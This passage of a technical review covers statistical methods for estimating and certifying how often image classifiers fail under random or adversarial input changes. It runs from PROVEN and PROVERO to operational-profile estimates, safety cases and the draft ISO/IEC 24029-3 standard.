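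To bring this below 1 in 10,000, $m$ must be at least $4.3\,\gamma\lVert a\rVert_2$. For an MNIST digit with 784 equal weights, $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is 28 times $\lVert a\rVert_2$, which is the same factor of $\sqrt d$ that separates random from chosen changes. The probabilistic certificate would then reach 6.5 times as far as the worst-case one.

That calculation keeps the linear functions fixed as the ball grows, but they actually change with its size. In a larger ball, each unit's input covers a wider range, so the two lines that bound its activation move apart. The next layer starts from this wider range and widens it further. The gains that Weng and colleagues measured were therefore much smaller, and they shrank as networks got deeper.

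| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 1.1 |

Weng and colleagues hypothesized that looser linear bounds explain this pattern, and another of their results supports this. When they weakened the guarantee for the four-layer network from 99.99% to 5%, the certified radius rose only from 0.01288 to 0.01295. With fixed linear functions, the formula would have allowed a radius 13 times as large, so the lower function must have become useless just beyond 0.01295, whatever the noise. Small convolutional networks with smooth units did better, with gains of up to 3.5 times, but a seven-layer network for small photographs gained almost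 nothing.

Where the linear functions are tight, the method can bound a failure probability of $10^{-12}$ as easily as one of 0.01, and it takes little more computation than the worst-case calculation. Each bound covers one wrong label, so bounding all failures of a ten-label classifier requires adding nine bounds. *Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness* (2023) uses formulas to estimate the failure rate over all wrong labels together, but does not bound it.

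The Gaussian version of *PROVEN* is less well justified, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size and the linear functions hold only inside the ball. Weng and colleagues kept the standard deviation to at most a third of the radius, so that any one pixel stays in range 99.7% of the time. But if 784 pixels each receive independent noise at that limit, they all stay in range only about 12% of the time.

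### The price of a guarantee in samples

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to plain random sampling. If $\hat p$ is the share of failures in $n$ independent tests,

$$\Pr\big[|\hat p - p| \ge \eta\big] \le 2e^{-2n\eta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

tests keep the error below $\eta$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Knowing $p$ to within 0.01 at 99% confidence takes $\ln(200)/0.0002$, or about 26,500 tests. Knowing it to within 0.001 takes 2.65 million. As with any plain sampling, the tester only has to run the model.

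The inequality does not adjust for how small $p$ is, so it requires far more tests than necessary for reliable models. Showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million tests without a failure, compared with 30,000 under the exact binomial bound. Chernoff's inequality reduces part of this excess because its likely error shrinks along with $p$.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, used Chernoff's inequality to answer the narrower question of whether the failure probability $p$ is at most a threshold $\theta$ or above $\theta + \eta$. The obvious approach is to estimate $p$ to within $\eta/2$ and compare the estimate with these limits. For $\eta = 0.001$ and 99% confidence, they calculated that this takes 55 million runs, or more than 1,083 hours on one graphics processor for a large image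 classifier. Their form of the inequality is loose. Hoeffding's inequality gives 10.6 million runs for the same accuracy, so savings measured against 55 million look about five times too large.

Their own program, PROVERO, saves runs by trying easy questions first:

1. Test whether $p$ is far below the threshold. If it clearly is, answer "yes".
2. Test whether $p$ is far above the threshold. If it clearly is, answer "no".
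3. Otherwise, halve the distance to the threshold on both sides and repeat.
4. Once the distance is down to $\eta$, run a single test that separates $\theta$ from $\theta + \eta$.

With a threshold of 0.1 and the same $\eta$ and confidence, the first test on the upper side takes fewer than 40 runs, and the final one takes about 7.5 million. Most models never reach the final test. For example, if the true failure probability is 0.3, Baluta and colleagues need 4,246 runs to answer "no".

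The tests of PROVERO covered 33 MNIST networks and five large ImageNet networks. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and $\eta = 0.001$, the MNIST networks took about 80,000 runs per image on average. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the ImageNet networks took roughly 650,000 to 750,000 runs. PROVERO gave a definite answer within 2,000 seconds per image in at least 98% of the ImageNet cases. ERAN, then one of the most scalable worst-case verifiers, timed out on all five ImageNet networks.

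A "yes" means only that $p$ is at most about one or two in a thousand, so a great many adversarial examples may still exist. The answers were nevertheless related to attack results. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest ball in which PROVERO still put the failure probability below 0.001, and compared its radius with the smallest change an attack needed. Using 25 images per network, they found an average correlation of 0.86 for projected gradient descent and 0.84 for a second attack. Nearly flat boundaries would produce this result, because the distance to the boundary would then determine both numbers. The correlation was weakest, at 0.39, for the second attack on one of the larger MNIST networks.

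### Looking at the results before the test is over

Stopping early can make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the sample size is fixed in advance. But a tester might compute an interval after each of ten equal batches and stop when one supports the desired conclusion. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value is about 19%. If the tester could keep checking forever, an interval would be certain to miss eventually.

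PROVERO avoids this because the number of tests has a known maximum, about 19 in the example above. The method divides the permitted 1% chance of error among the tests. The chance that any test gives a wrong answer is at most the sum of these shares, so it stays within 1%.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, instead used an interval that is valid at every sample size at once. Its half-width after $n$ tests is

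$$\varepsilon(\delta, n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}.$$

The tester can check the confidence interval after each test, and stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the tolerated failure rate. After 10,000 tests at 99% confidence, its half-width is 0.027, compared with 0.016 from Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed sample size. The interval is wider because it must remain valid whenever the tester stops.

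Near $p = 0$, the adaptive interval has the same weakness as Hoeffding's. It requires about 3,800 tests to show with 99.99% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 5% of changes, even if the model passes every test. The exact binomial bound requires 180, if the tester fixes that number beforehand. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the adaptive interval would require trillions of tests.

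### Two samples instead of a thousand

Very small probabilities still called for splitting. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned it into a test with a stated error rate. Their "last particle" method replaces one sample at a time:

1. Draw $N$ changes and compute their scores, as in ordinary splitting.
2. Find the sample furthest from failure and take its score as the new level.
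3. Replace that sample with a copy of another one, moved by $t$ small random steps that must stay above the level.
4. If every sample now makes the network fail, stop and refuse the certificate. If this hasn't happened after a set number of rounds, certify that $p$ is below the critical value $p_c$.

When the noise is Gaussian, the program takes each random step by adding a little fresh noise to the sample and shrinking the result slightly. This leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the program only has to reject steps that fall below the level. For uniform noise, it moves a Gaussian sample and converts each coordinate to a uniform one.

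Each round lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by $1/N$ on average. If every replacement were an independent draw from the region above the level, the number of rounds needed to reach failure would follow a Poisson distribution with mean $N \ln(1/p)$. The tester can use this distribution to set the limit on rounds. For $p_c = 10^{-10}$ and $N = 2$ samples, a network exactly at the critical value takes 46 rounds on average and has a 1% chance of lasting 64, so a limit of 64 rounds keeps the chance of a wrong certificate to 1%. With 50 steps per replacement, the whole test takes about 3,200 model runs. Plain sampling would need 46 billion runs without a failure for the same guarantee.

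Ordinary splitting would use about 10 million runs to reach $10^{-10}$ at the settings that Tit and colleagues give as typical for Webb's method (1,000 samples and 1,000 moves each). They put their own saving at four orders of magnitude. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because ordinary splitting measures the failure probability, while a certificate only requires knowing which side of $p_c$ it lies on. With two samples and a true failure probability of $10^{-10}$, a typical estimate is about 7,000 times too low, which makes it useless as a measurement.

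Even as a test, two samples are imprecise. A network that never fails always passes, but one that can fail passes nine times out of ten only if its true failure probability is below about $7 \times 10^{-17}$, more than a million times lower than required. Using 20 samples raises this threshold to about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ but takes eight times as much computation.

The 1% error rate also depends on the replacements being nearly independent. Tit and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error caused by dependence between them shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows, but nobody can tell from a single run whether 50 steps are enough. With two samples, every replacement starts from the one survivor. If that survivor is in a region that doesn't lead to a real error, the search loses the narrow region that does, and the method will wrongly certify the network.

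### Following the gradient

Both forms of splitting move samples in random directions and keep the useful moves. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, used the network's gradient to choose better ones. A gradient is no help at the hard edge of a level, so they replaced the levels with smooth weights. Let $V(x)$ be how far a sample is from failure, with $V = 0$ for samples that fail. The sampler gives each sample a weight of $e^{-\beta V(x)}$ and raises $\beta$ in stages from zero to infinity. At zero the samples follow the original distribution, and in the limit only failures remain. The failure probability is again a product of manageable factors:

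$$p = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}_{\beta_k}\!\left[e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(X)}\right].$$

Between stages, each sample gets a random push, and the slope of the score then steers it for several steps. A final accept-or-reject step keeps the distribution correct. This technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, needs the gradient with respect to the input, which a tester can compute only with access to the network's internals.

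Tit and colleagues compared the sampler with Webb's splitting on a linear model whose true failure probability they knew. They averaged 200 repetitions at each setting and counted each gradient as two model runs. At a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, using the gradient gave a modest advantage that disappeared as the number of model runs grew. At $10^{-12}$, it gave clearly smaller errors even with many model runs. A version with the same smooth weights but random moves did badly at $10^{-12}$, so the improvement came from the gradient.

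A linear model is the easiest case, because its gradient points straight at the nearest failure from everywhere. In a nonlinear model, gradients can lead samples to a local maximum that falls short of failure. The estimate is right on average but has no error bound for a finite number of samples. Rare-event estimates of this kind tend to be too low in most runs and much too high in a few, so someone who makes a single run is more likely to underestimate the network's failure rate than to overestimate it.

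### Rotated photographs and altered prompts

The rare-event experiments added noise to each pixel separately, but a camera on a bumpy road produces tilted and blurred pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore rotated or blurred the whole image by an amount drawn at random. The sampling argument still holds because it requires only independent draws.

The CIFAR-10 experiments allowed rotations of up to 35 degrees either way. An ordinarily trained ResNet18 labelled 76.8% of randomly rotated images correctly, but only 26.9% of images were labelled correctly at every angle in a grid search. The method certified a failure probability below 5% for 32.0% of images. So on most images the network was usually right, but it either failed on more than 5% of rotations or came too close to that rate to be certified.

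Adversarial training against pixel changes raised the certified share of images under blur from 3.4% to 18.8% but lowered it under rotation from 32.0% to 15.4%. The last figure is below the 16.5% of images on which the adversarially trained network withstood the grid search, although allowing some failures should raise it. One reason is that the method requires every output to move by no more than half the gap between the two highest outputs, which is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same. On ImageNet, the method certified a ResNet for 57.8% of images under rotation, at the same 5% tolerance and 99.99% confidence.

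*CC-Cert* (2021) is an earlier method for rotations and similar changes, and the half-gap condition comes from there. Zhao describes it as plain sampling combined with the Cramér–Chernoff inequality. If $Z$ is the largest movement in any output and $d$ is half the gap, then for every positive $t$

$$\Pr[Z \ge d] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}.$$

Counting failures treats a near miss the same as a comfortable success. This inequality uses the size of $Z$, so the bound can be far below $1/n$ if the outputs move very little in every test. But the tester has to estimate the average of $e^{tZ}$ from the same samples, and a rare change that moves the outputs a long way could dominate that average without appearing in any of the samples.

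Image generators pose a further difficulty because their images have no correct label and the same prompt produces a different picture each time. ProTIP, a method from 2024, was the first to estimate probabilistic robustness for them. According to Zhao, it changes characters in the prompt at random, generates one set of images from the original prompt and another from the altered one, and tests whether the two sets differ. It stops generating images once the difference is clear, and uses the same adaptive interval as Zhang and colleagues for the overall rate. This test can be wrong. If it raised a false alarm 5% of the time and nobody corrected for it, a generator that never failed would appear to fail on about 5% of altered prompts.

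The table compares the methods for judging a model around a single input.

| Method | Result | Usable for $p$ near zero? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PROVEN* | Upper bound, for one wrong label and independent noise | Yes, if the linear functions are tight | All parameters |
| Baluta and colleagues | Yes or no to a threshold, at a chosen confidence | Costly below about 0.001 | Outputs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Interval valid whenever the test stops | No | Outputs |
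| *CC-Cert* | Upper bound based on near misses | Only if the samples represent the largest movements | Outputs |
| Last particle | Yes or no to a threshold, if the samples mix well | Yes | Output scores |
| Gradient-guided sampler | Estimate without a bound | Yes | Scores and gradients |

### One sample for every level of confidence

None of these methods shows how a classifier behaves around untested inputs. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, proposed a guarantee for new inputs from the same distribution. It applies to inputs on which the network is confident, because any useful classifier must have some inputs close to a decision boundary.

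For each image in a large random sample, the method records the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A separate local check, either an attack or a formal verifier, supplies the distance. Each image becomes a point on a two-dimensional chart, however many pixels it has. For a chosen confidence $\kappa$ and distance $\rho$, the worrying images are in one corner of the chart, where confidence is at least $\kappa$ and the nearest adversarial example is closer than $\rho$.

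The sample is large enough to be an ε-net, with high probability. This means that it has at least one point in every such corner that contains a share $\epsilon$ or more of all inputs. An empty corner therefore contains less than $\epsilon$. If at least a share $q$ of inputs reach confidence $\kappa$, then

$$\Pr\big[\text{distance} < \rho \;\big|\; \text{confidence} \ge \kappa\big] < \frac{\epsilon}{q}.$$

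The guarantee holds for all pairs of $\kappa$ and $\rho$ at once, so the tester can choose them after seeing the results. This is possible even though there are infinitely many pairs, because the corners can pick out points in only a limited number of ways. Given any three points on the chart, a corner that includes the point with the greatest distance and the point with the lowest confidence must also include the third. Corners can therefore separate two points in every possible way but never three, which means that their VC dimension is 2. The required sample size depends on this dimension, $\epsilon$ and the permitted chance of error. It does not depend on the number of pixels, labels or parameters, though each of them can make the local check slower.

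For $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and 99% confidence, Blohm and colleagues needed 989,534 images. For a single pair chosen in advance, about 46,000 images would be enough if none fell in the corner. With $q = 0.01$, the larger sample guarantees that fewer than 1% of sufficiently confident predictions have an adversarial example closer than the stated distance. A much smaller $\epsilon$ would require many more images, because the sample size grows slightly faster than $1/\epsilon$.

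What the guarantee covers depends on the local check. If the check is an attack, the guarantee covers only what that attack would find on new images, and attacks such as projected gradient descent need gradients. A formal verifier gives distances that are safe, but it is slow and needs the network's parameters. When Blohm and colleagues used a verifier, they used 31,635 images and settled for a bound of 5%. The full procedure took between 12 seconds and about five hours, with the longest time for an adversarially trained network with 9.5 million parameters.

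They checked the results on unseen test images in 230 trials with 40 networks. In 211 trials, the bounds held on the test images at every confidence level. They traced many of the 19 exceptions to a few splits of the data and suspected that those splits differed from the true distribution.

This suspicion matters because they reached a million images only by adding Gaussian noise to the validation images, so the images weren't independent. Their theory allows for a mismatch between the sampled and true distributions. If the two differ by at most $\Lambda$ in the probability of any event, the bound becomes $(\epsilon + \Lambda)/(q - \Lambda)$. With the settings above, a mismatch of 0.001 weakens the guarantee from 1% to 12%, and a mismatch of 0.005 leaves no guarantee. Noisy copies of a limited set of photographs almost certainly differ from the true distribution by more than 0.005, so the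 evidence for these bounds comes from the 211 successful trials rather than the theorem.

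## From one input to a classifier in use, 2020 to 2025

Blohm and colleagues' guarantee depended on how closely their sampled images matched the ones the classifier would receive in use. Any estimate of a classifier's failure rate in use depends on the same match, however precise the estimates around individual images are.

As the road-sign example showed, the same local failure probabilities can produce very different overall failure rates, depending on how often the hard images occur. The local probabilities don't measure that frequency, or what happens on inputs unlike any of the test images.

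### An average of averages

In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang and colleagues defined a measure for the whole classifier, the total statistical robustness metric. It is a nested expectation, an average of averages:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{X'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid X)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(X')\neq Y]\big]\Big].$$

The outer average runs over images $X$ with true labels $Y$, drawn from the data distribution $D$. The inner average runs over altered copies $X'$ of each image and equals the failure probability around that image. Despite its name, the metric measures failures, so a lower value is better. It describes how often a classifier fails on images like those in $D$ with random disturbances added, for example when the test photographs are cleaner than the images a camera will deliver in use.

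This average is much easier to estimate than its smallest ingredients. With $N$ images and $C$ altered copies of each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p(X)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(X)(1-p(X))\,]}{C}\right).$$

Extra copies of each image reduce only the second term. Suppose the classifier fails on half the copies of 5% of images and on no copies of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 2.5%. With 10,000 images and one copy of each, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points, and unlimited copies would lower it only to 0.11. Wang and colleagues found that one copy per image was often accurate enough. Multilevel splitting is unnecessary here because images with tiny failure probabilities hardly affect the overall rate.

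### From training images to new ones

A measure is more useful to developers if its value on the training images also holds for new ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs, for one type of network. The network was adversarially trained against changes of up to about 8/255.

| Test condition | Training images | New images | Gap |
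|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 96.3 | 88.1 | 8.2 |
| Uniform noise of up to 8/255 | 96.3 | 88.1 | 8.2 |
| Uniform noise about three times as large | 94.9 | 86.1 | 8.8 |
| Worst-case attack of up to 8/255 | 67.3 | 40.1 | 27.2 |

Accuracy under noise carried over to new images about as well as ordinary accuracy did, while accuracy under attack was 27 points lower on new images than on training images. The comparison relies on this one training method because the other networks, trained on clean or noisy images, got at most 3.1% right under attack even on their training images and so had almost no accuracy to lose.

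Wang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason, using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of networks can fit random labels. A family that fits them well can memorise its training data without learning anything that applies to new images. For random noise, their upper bound on the gap between performance on training and new data grows only with the logarithm of the number of units in the widest layer, as it does for clean images, because noisy copies are just another set of images. For worst-case loss, earlier work had shown that the complexity is at least proportional to the square root of the input dimension. This suggests a larger gap in high dimensions but doesn't prove one, since a looser bound doesn't mean the gap itself is larger.

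Both kinds of image in this experiment came from the same collection. The result therefore may not hold for a classifier that receives inputs in different proportions when in use.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Zhao and colleagues, who defined the overall misclassification rate $\lambda$, proposed a way to bring in those proportions. They divide the input space into $m$ small cells and compute

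$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the failure probability inside cell $i$ and $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the share of inputs in use that fall there. This is the sum over operations from software testing, with regions in place of operations. They demonstrated it on a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a network must give one of two labels to points in a square with sides of length 1.

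1. Choose the cell size. Each cell should be small enough to contain only one true label. In the challenge data, the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 of them.
2. Estimate each cell's weight. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The height of the total at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, approximates $\mathrm{Op}_i$.
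3. Find each cell's true label. If the cell contains labelled data, use that label. If it is empty, run the classifier on random points inside it and take the most common answer as the truth. If it contains data with different labels, set $\lambda_i$ to 1.
4. Estimate each remaining $\lambda_i$ by drawing random points uniformly inside the cell and counting the wrong answers.
5. Add up the products, and combine the uncertainties.

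For the last step, the method treats all the estimates as independent. Writing $V$ for the variance of an estimate, the variance of the total is then

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\lambda_i^2\,V[\mathrm{Op}_i] + \mathrm{Op}_i^2\,V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\,V[\mathrm{Op}_i]\Big).$$

An upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, if the total is roughly Gaussian.

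### Three cells and two patterns of use

Suppose there are only three cells, and the classifier is weakest in cell C, where it fails half the time. The table gives its overall failure rate at two sites that use it differently.

| Cell | Failure probability | Share of use, site 1 | Contribution | Share of use, site 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |
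| B | 0.01 | 0.0999 | 0.0010 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.0019 | 1 | 0.054 |

At site 1, cell C accounts for less than 3% of the failures because inputs rarely fall there. At site 2, it accounts for 93%, and the same classifier fails about 27 times as often. Averaging the cells with equal weight gives 0.17, which is wrong for both sites.

The uncertainty also depends on how precisely the tester knows the weights. With 10,000 test points in each cell and exactly known weights, the upper bound at site 1 is 0.0025. If the tester knows the weight of cell C, the rarest cell, only to within a standard error of 0.001, the bound rises to 0.0031. Most of the variance then comes from uncertainty about how often inputs fall in that cell, which more testing inside the cells cannot remove.

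### Estimates that fall below the test error

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens points, to two artificial sets of points and, in simplified form, to two image collections.

| Data | Cells tested | Error rate on test data | Estimated $\lambda$ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 |
| Artificial points, sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 |
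| Artificial points, dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.0235 | 0.037 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 0.0853 | 0.234 | none |

In the first three rows, the upper bound is lower than the error rate on test data, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness. But their method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and if the test points do too, the error rate on those points is a direct estimate of the same $\lambda$.

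The rule for empty cells may explain much of the difference. The difference is largest in the sparse data, where one would expect the most empty cells. If a network is wrong about 90% of an empty cell, its own vote makes the wrong label the "true" one, and the cell counts as 10% failures instead of 90%. Zhao and colleagues rule out such cells by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest asking people to label suspicious regions.

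The bounds are also implausibly tight. The weights cannot be independent, since they add up to one. The bumps were also 0.2 wide, or fifty cell widths, so each data point influences many cells, and errors in neighbouring weights rise and fall together instead of cancelling. In addition, the published bounds follow from the formula only if the table's variance column actually holds standard deviations. If it does hold variances, the bound for the Siemens points would be about 0.0088, still only half the test error.

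### Too many cells to visit

Images have too many dimensions to cover with an exhaustive grid, so Zhao and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided this compressed space into cells, and ran multilevel splitting on norm balls around images from the cells with the highest weights. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the 23,000 cells in the CIFAR-10 run would take about 43 hours on one machine. Those cells are a tiny fraction of the $10^{16}$ that would result from dividing the range of each of the 16 numbers into ten intervals.

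The untested cells limit how low a failure rate the result can support. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and counting every input in the rest as a failure. This is cautious, but the estimate can then never fall below 0.01. Showing that $\lambda$ is below 1 in 10,000 would require testing cells that cover more than 99.99% of use.

The weights also get harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. In the standard theory of kernel density estimation, halving the typical error takes about 8 times as much data in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as much in 16. The weights of rare regions are the hardest to estimate. A region that receives one input in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a collection of 10,000 images. If it is absent, the tester has to guess both its weight and its true label.

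Dong and colleagues replaced the grid with a random sample. They draw $k$ images from the dataset, estimate the failure probability $\lambda_i$ around each, and take a weighted average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated density of use at image $i$. This makes the work affordable, but it seems to count common inputs twice. If the dataset follows the operational profile, as the method assumes, common inputs already appear more often in the sample, and the weights then favour them again. Take two regions of equal size that receive 90% and 10% of inputs. A sample of 100 images contains about 90 from the first and 10 from the second, and the weights are in the ratio 9 to 1. The second region's share of the average is therefore $10/(810+10)$, or 1.2%, instead of 10%. A plain average over the sampled images would have given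 the right share.

This could partly explain a surprising result on MNIST. Dong and colleagues estimated that an ordinarily trained network misclassifies 0.047% of inputs, although it got 2.35% of the test images wrong.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to three practical systems. The first was an object detector for an underwater vehicle, tested in a simulated wave tank with six kinds of object, such as pipes and oil barrels, and the second was a detector for five traffic signs on a real wheeled robot. The third, CORONET, is a hospital decision tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. It has only 11 inputs and three possible outputs, so they could compare their estimates with 100,000 plain random samples. The two agreed, which is reassuring about the calculation on a small problem. But each image from the underwater vehicle contains 196,608 numbers,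 which the researchers compressed to eight.

### Errors that users will meet

Knowing where a classifier is used also helps developers decide which errors to look for. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "operational adversarial examples" for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in future use. Such an example must look realistic, but a realistic image may still be unlikely in use. For instance, a delivery robot in Oslo will probably never take a clear photograph of a camel on a road.

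They wanted to avoid using tests to find a classifier's equivalent of software faults that appear once in 5,000 years. In the three-cell example, removing every failure in cell C would lower the failure rate at site 1 by less than 3%, while halving the failures in cell B would lower it by about 26%.

Testing in exact proportion to use has the opposite weakness, because it finds few errors per test. Zhao and colleagues proposed a compromise in five steps:

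1. Estimate the operational profile and build a dataset that follows it.
2. Pick starting images that are both common in use and likely to lie near errors.
3. Search around each one with the help of gradients, keeping to changes that look natural.
4. Retrain the classifier on the errors found.
5. Estimate its reliability again, and return to step 2 if it is still too low.

The distribution of inputs within a small region is usually unknown, so the proposal uses the naturalness requirement in its place. When the researchers published the proposal, they had not yet built the tool or compared it with other testing methods. They excluded deliberate attackers.

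Retraining does not always improve reliability. In Dong and colleagues' robot, adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision (a standard accuracy score for object detection) from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. They concluded that a loss of ordinary accuracy this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

Concentrating on common errors can also hide a serious weakness in a rare class. If one image in 10,000 shows an ambulance and the classifier misses every ambulance, $\lambda$ rises by only 0.0001. A single overall rate is the wrong target when some errors do far more harm than others. Zhao and colleagues' cell method can estimate each kind of error separately, such as reading a red traffic light as green or a green one as red. Wang and colleagues changed the loss so that errors on the digit 8 counted a hundred times as much as errors on other digits. Both approaches require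 someone to decide in advance which classes matter, and estimating a separate rate for ambulances requires enough pictures of them.

### An estimate inside a safety case

A misread image causes harm only when a system acts on it. Dong and colleagues therefore made their estimate part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, and British nuclear regulation requires one. Their safety case starts with the claim that the whole vehicle is safe and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

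For the underwater vehicle, they first held a hazard and operability study, in which experts review the design using prompts such as "too late" and "wrong value". One hazard was a misclassified object. The path-planning software receives the wrong label and may then steer the vehicle too close to a pipeline or turbine. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, connects the misclassification to the loss of a safe distance.

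Suppose the vehicle may lose its safe distance at most once in 100,000 approaches, and loses it only if the classifier misreads the object and the acoustic guidance also fails. If the guidance fails once in 100 approaches, independently of the classifier, the classifier may misread at most one object in 1,000. By the zero-failure bound, about 3,000 independent approaches without a misreading would support that limit at 95% confidence. If the guidance instead fails in one of every ten approaches where the classifier misreads the object, the limit drops to one in 10,000 and the test needs about 30,000 approaches. The experiments with separately written software versions showed that assuming independence is risky.

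Dong and colleagues left several parts of this argument open. They recommended basing the vehicle's safety target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but warned that such records may be lacking. They gave no figure for the target, so nobody can check whether the estimated $\lambda$ is low enough. They also covered only classification. The detector must locate an object, notice it in time and keep track of it, and each of these tasks needs its own measure. To make trials roughly independent, they counted only the image in which an object first comes into view, because repeated frames of the same pipe are not separate tests. Whoever writes the safety case must also justify every assumption behind the cell method, such as one true label per cell, for the application.

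In 2025, Zhao still described the step from model to system as an open problem. The distribution of changes has to reflect the conditions of use, the definition of failure has to match failures of the system, and the final claim has to account for the uncertainty in each estimate. Zhao called for case studies that follow this path from start to finish.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series requires

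The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two parts of a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021), is a technical report on existing methods, and Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods for proving robustness. Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025), covers statistical methods and is still a draft, dated December 2025. ISO/IEC lists voting on the draft as closed on 28 April 2026 but still describes it as under development, so its requirements may change.

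The draft includes failure probabilities under "statistical reliability engineering", with multilevel splitting as one example. Before the assessment, testers would have to fix a critical probability that suits the task and the conditions of use. The network counts as robust if its probability of violating the required property is below that threshold. The clause gives no value for the threshold, which is reasonable for a standard that covers many applications. It also sets no confidence level, so a tester could compare a bare estimate with the threshold and ignore its uncertainty. ISO/IEC warn that these methods are "not sound", meaning that they can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee the absence of failures.

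That clause concerns local robustness. For the wider range of inputs, the draft requires test data that represent the domain of use, and each part of the domain has to meet its own threshold. This exposes poor performance in rare conditions that a weighted total would hide, but it doesn't give a failure rate in use. The draft also treats a change in the proportions of different inputs as a robustness problem. Its example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women, whose measured performance may change if 80% of the speakers are men. Operators would therefore have to keep collecting representative data after deployment and test the network against the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher.

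## The same models measured both ways, 2021 to 2026

Many robustness studies already run worst-case attacks, so also measuring a failure probability is worthwhile only if it adds information. Within the norm ball used for the attack, it can add information only about images that the model gets wrong after some change, because the failure probability around every other image is zero.

From 2021, researchers trained networks for goals between average and worst-case performance. They also began to test the same networks with both attacks and random noise.

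### Between the average loss and the largest

The noise training that Wang and colleagues studied lowers a network's average loss over random changes. Adversarial training lowers the largest loss that an attack can find. Rice and colleagues proposed a family of measures in 2021 that runs from one to the other:

$$\lVert L\rVert_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

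At $q=1$ the measure is the average loss. As $q$ grows, the highest losses count for more, and in the limit the measure equals the largest loss, ignoring changes whose total probability is zero.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, objected that this norm is hard to compute during training and that no clear rule connects $q$ to the robustness of the result. They proposed to minimise a quantile instead, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

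$$Q_\rho = \min\big\{u : \Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}[L(\theta,x+\delta,y) > u] \le \rho\big\}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the quantile is 1 when the failure probability is above $\rho$ and 0 otherwise. A developer who can tolerate failures on 1% of changes sets $\rho = 0.01$.

The quantile is difficult to minimise, because it is neither smooth nor convex. Robey and colleagues therefore trained with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of changes:

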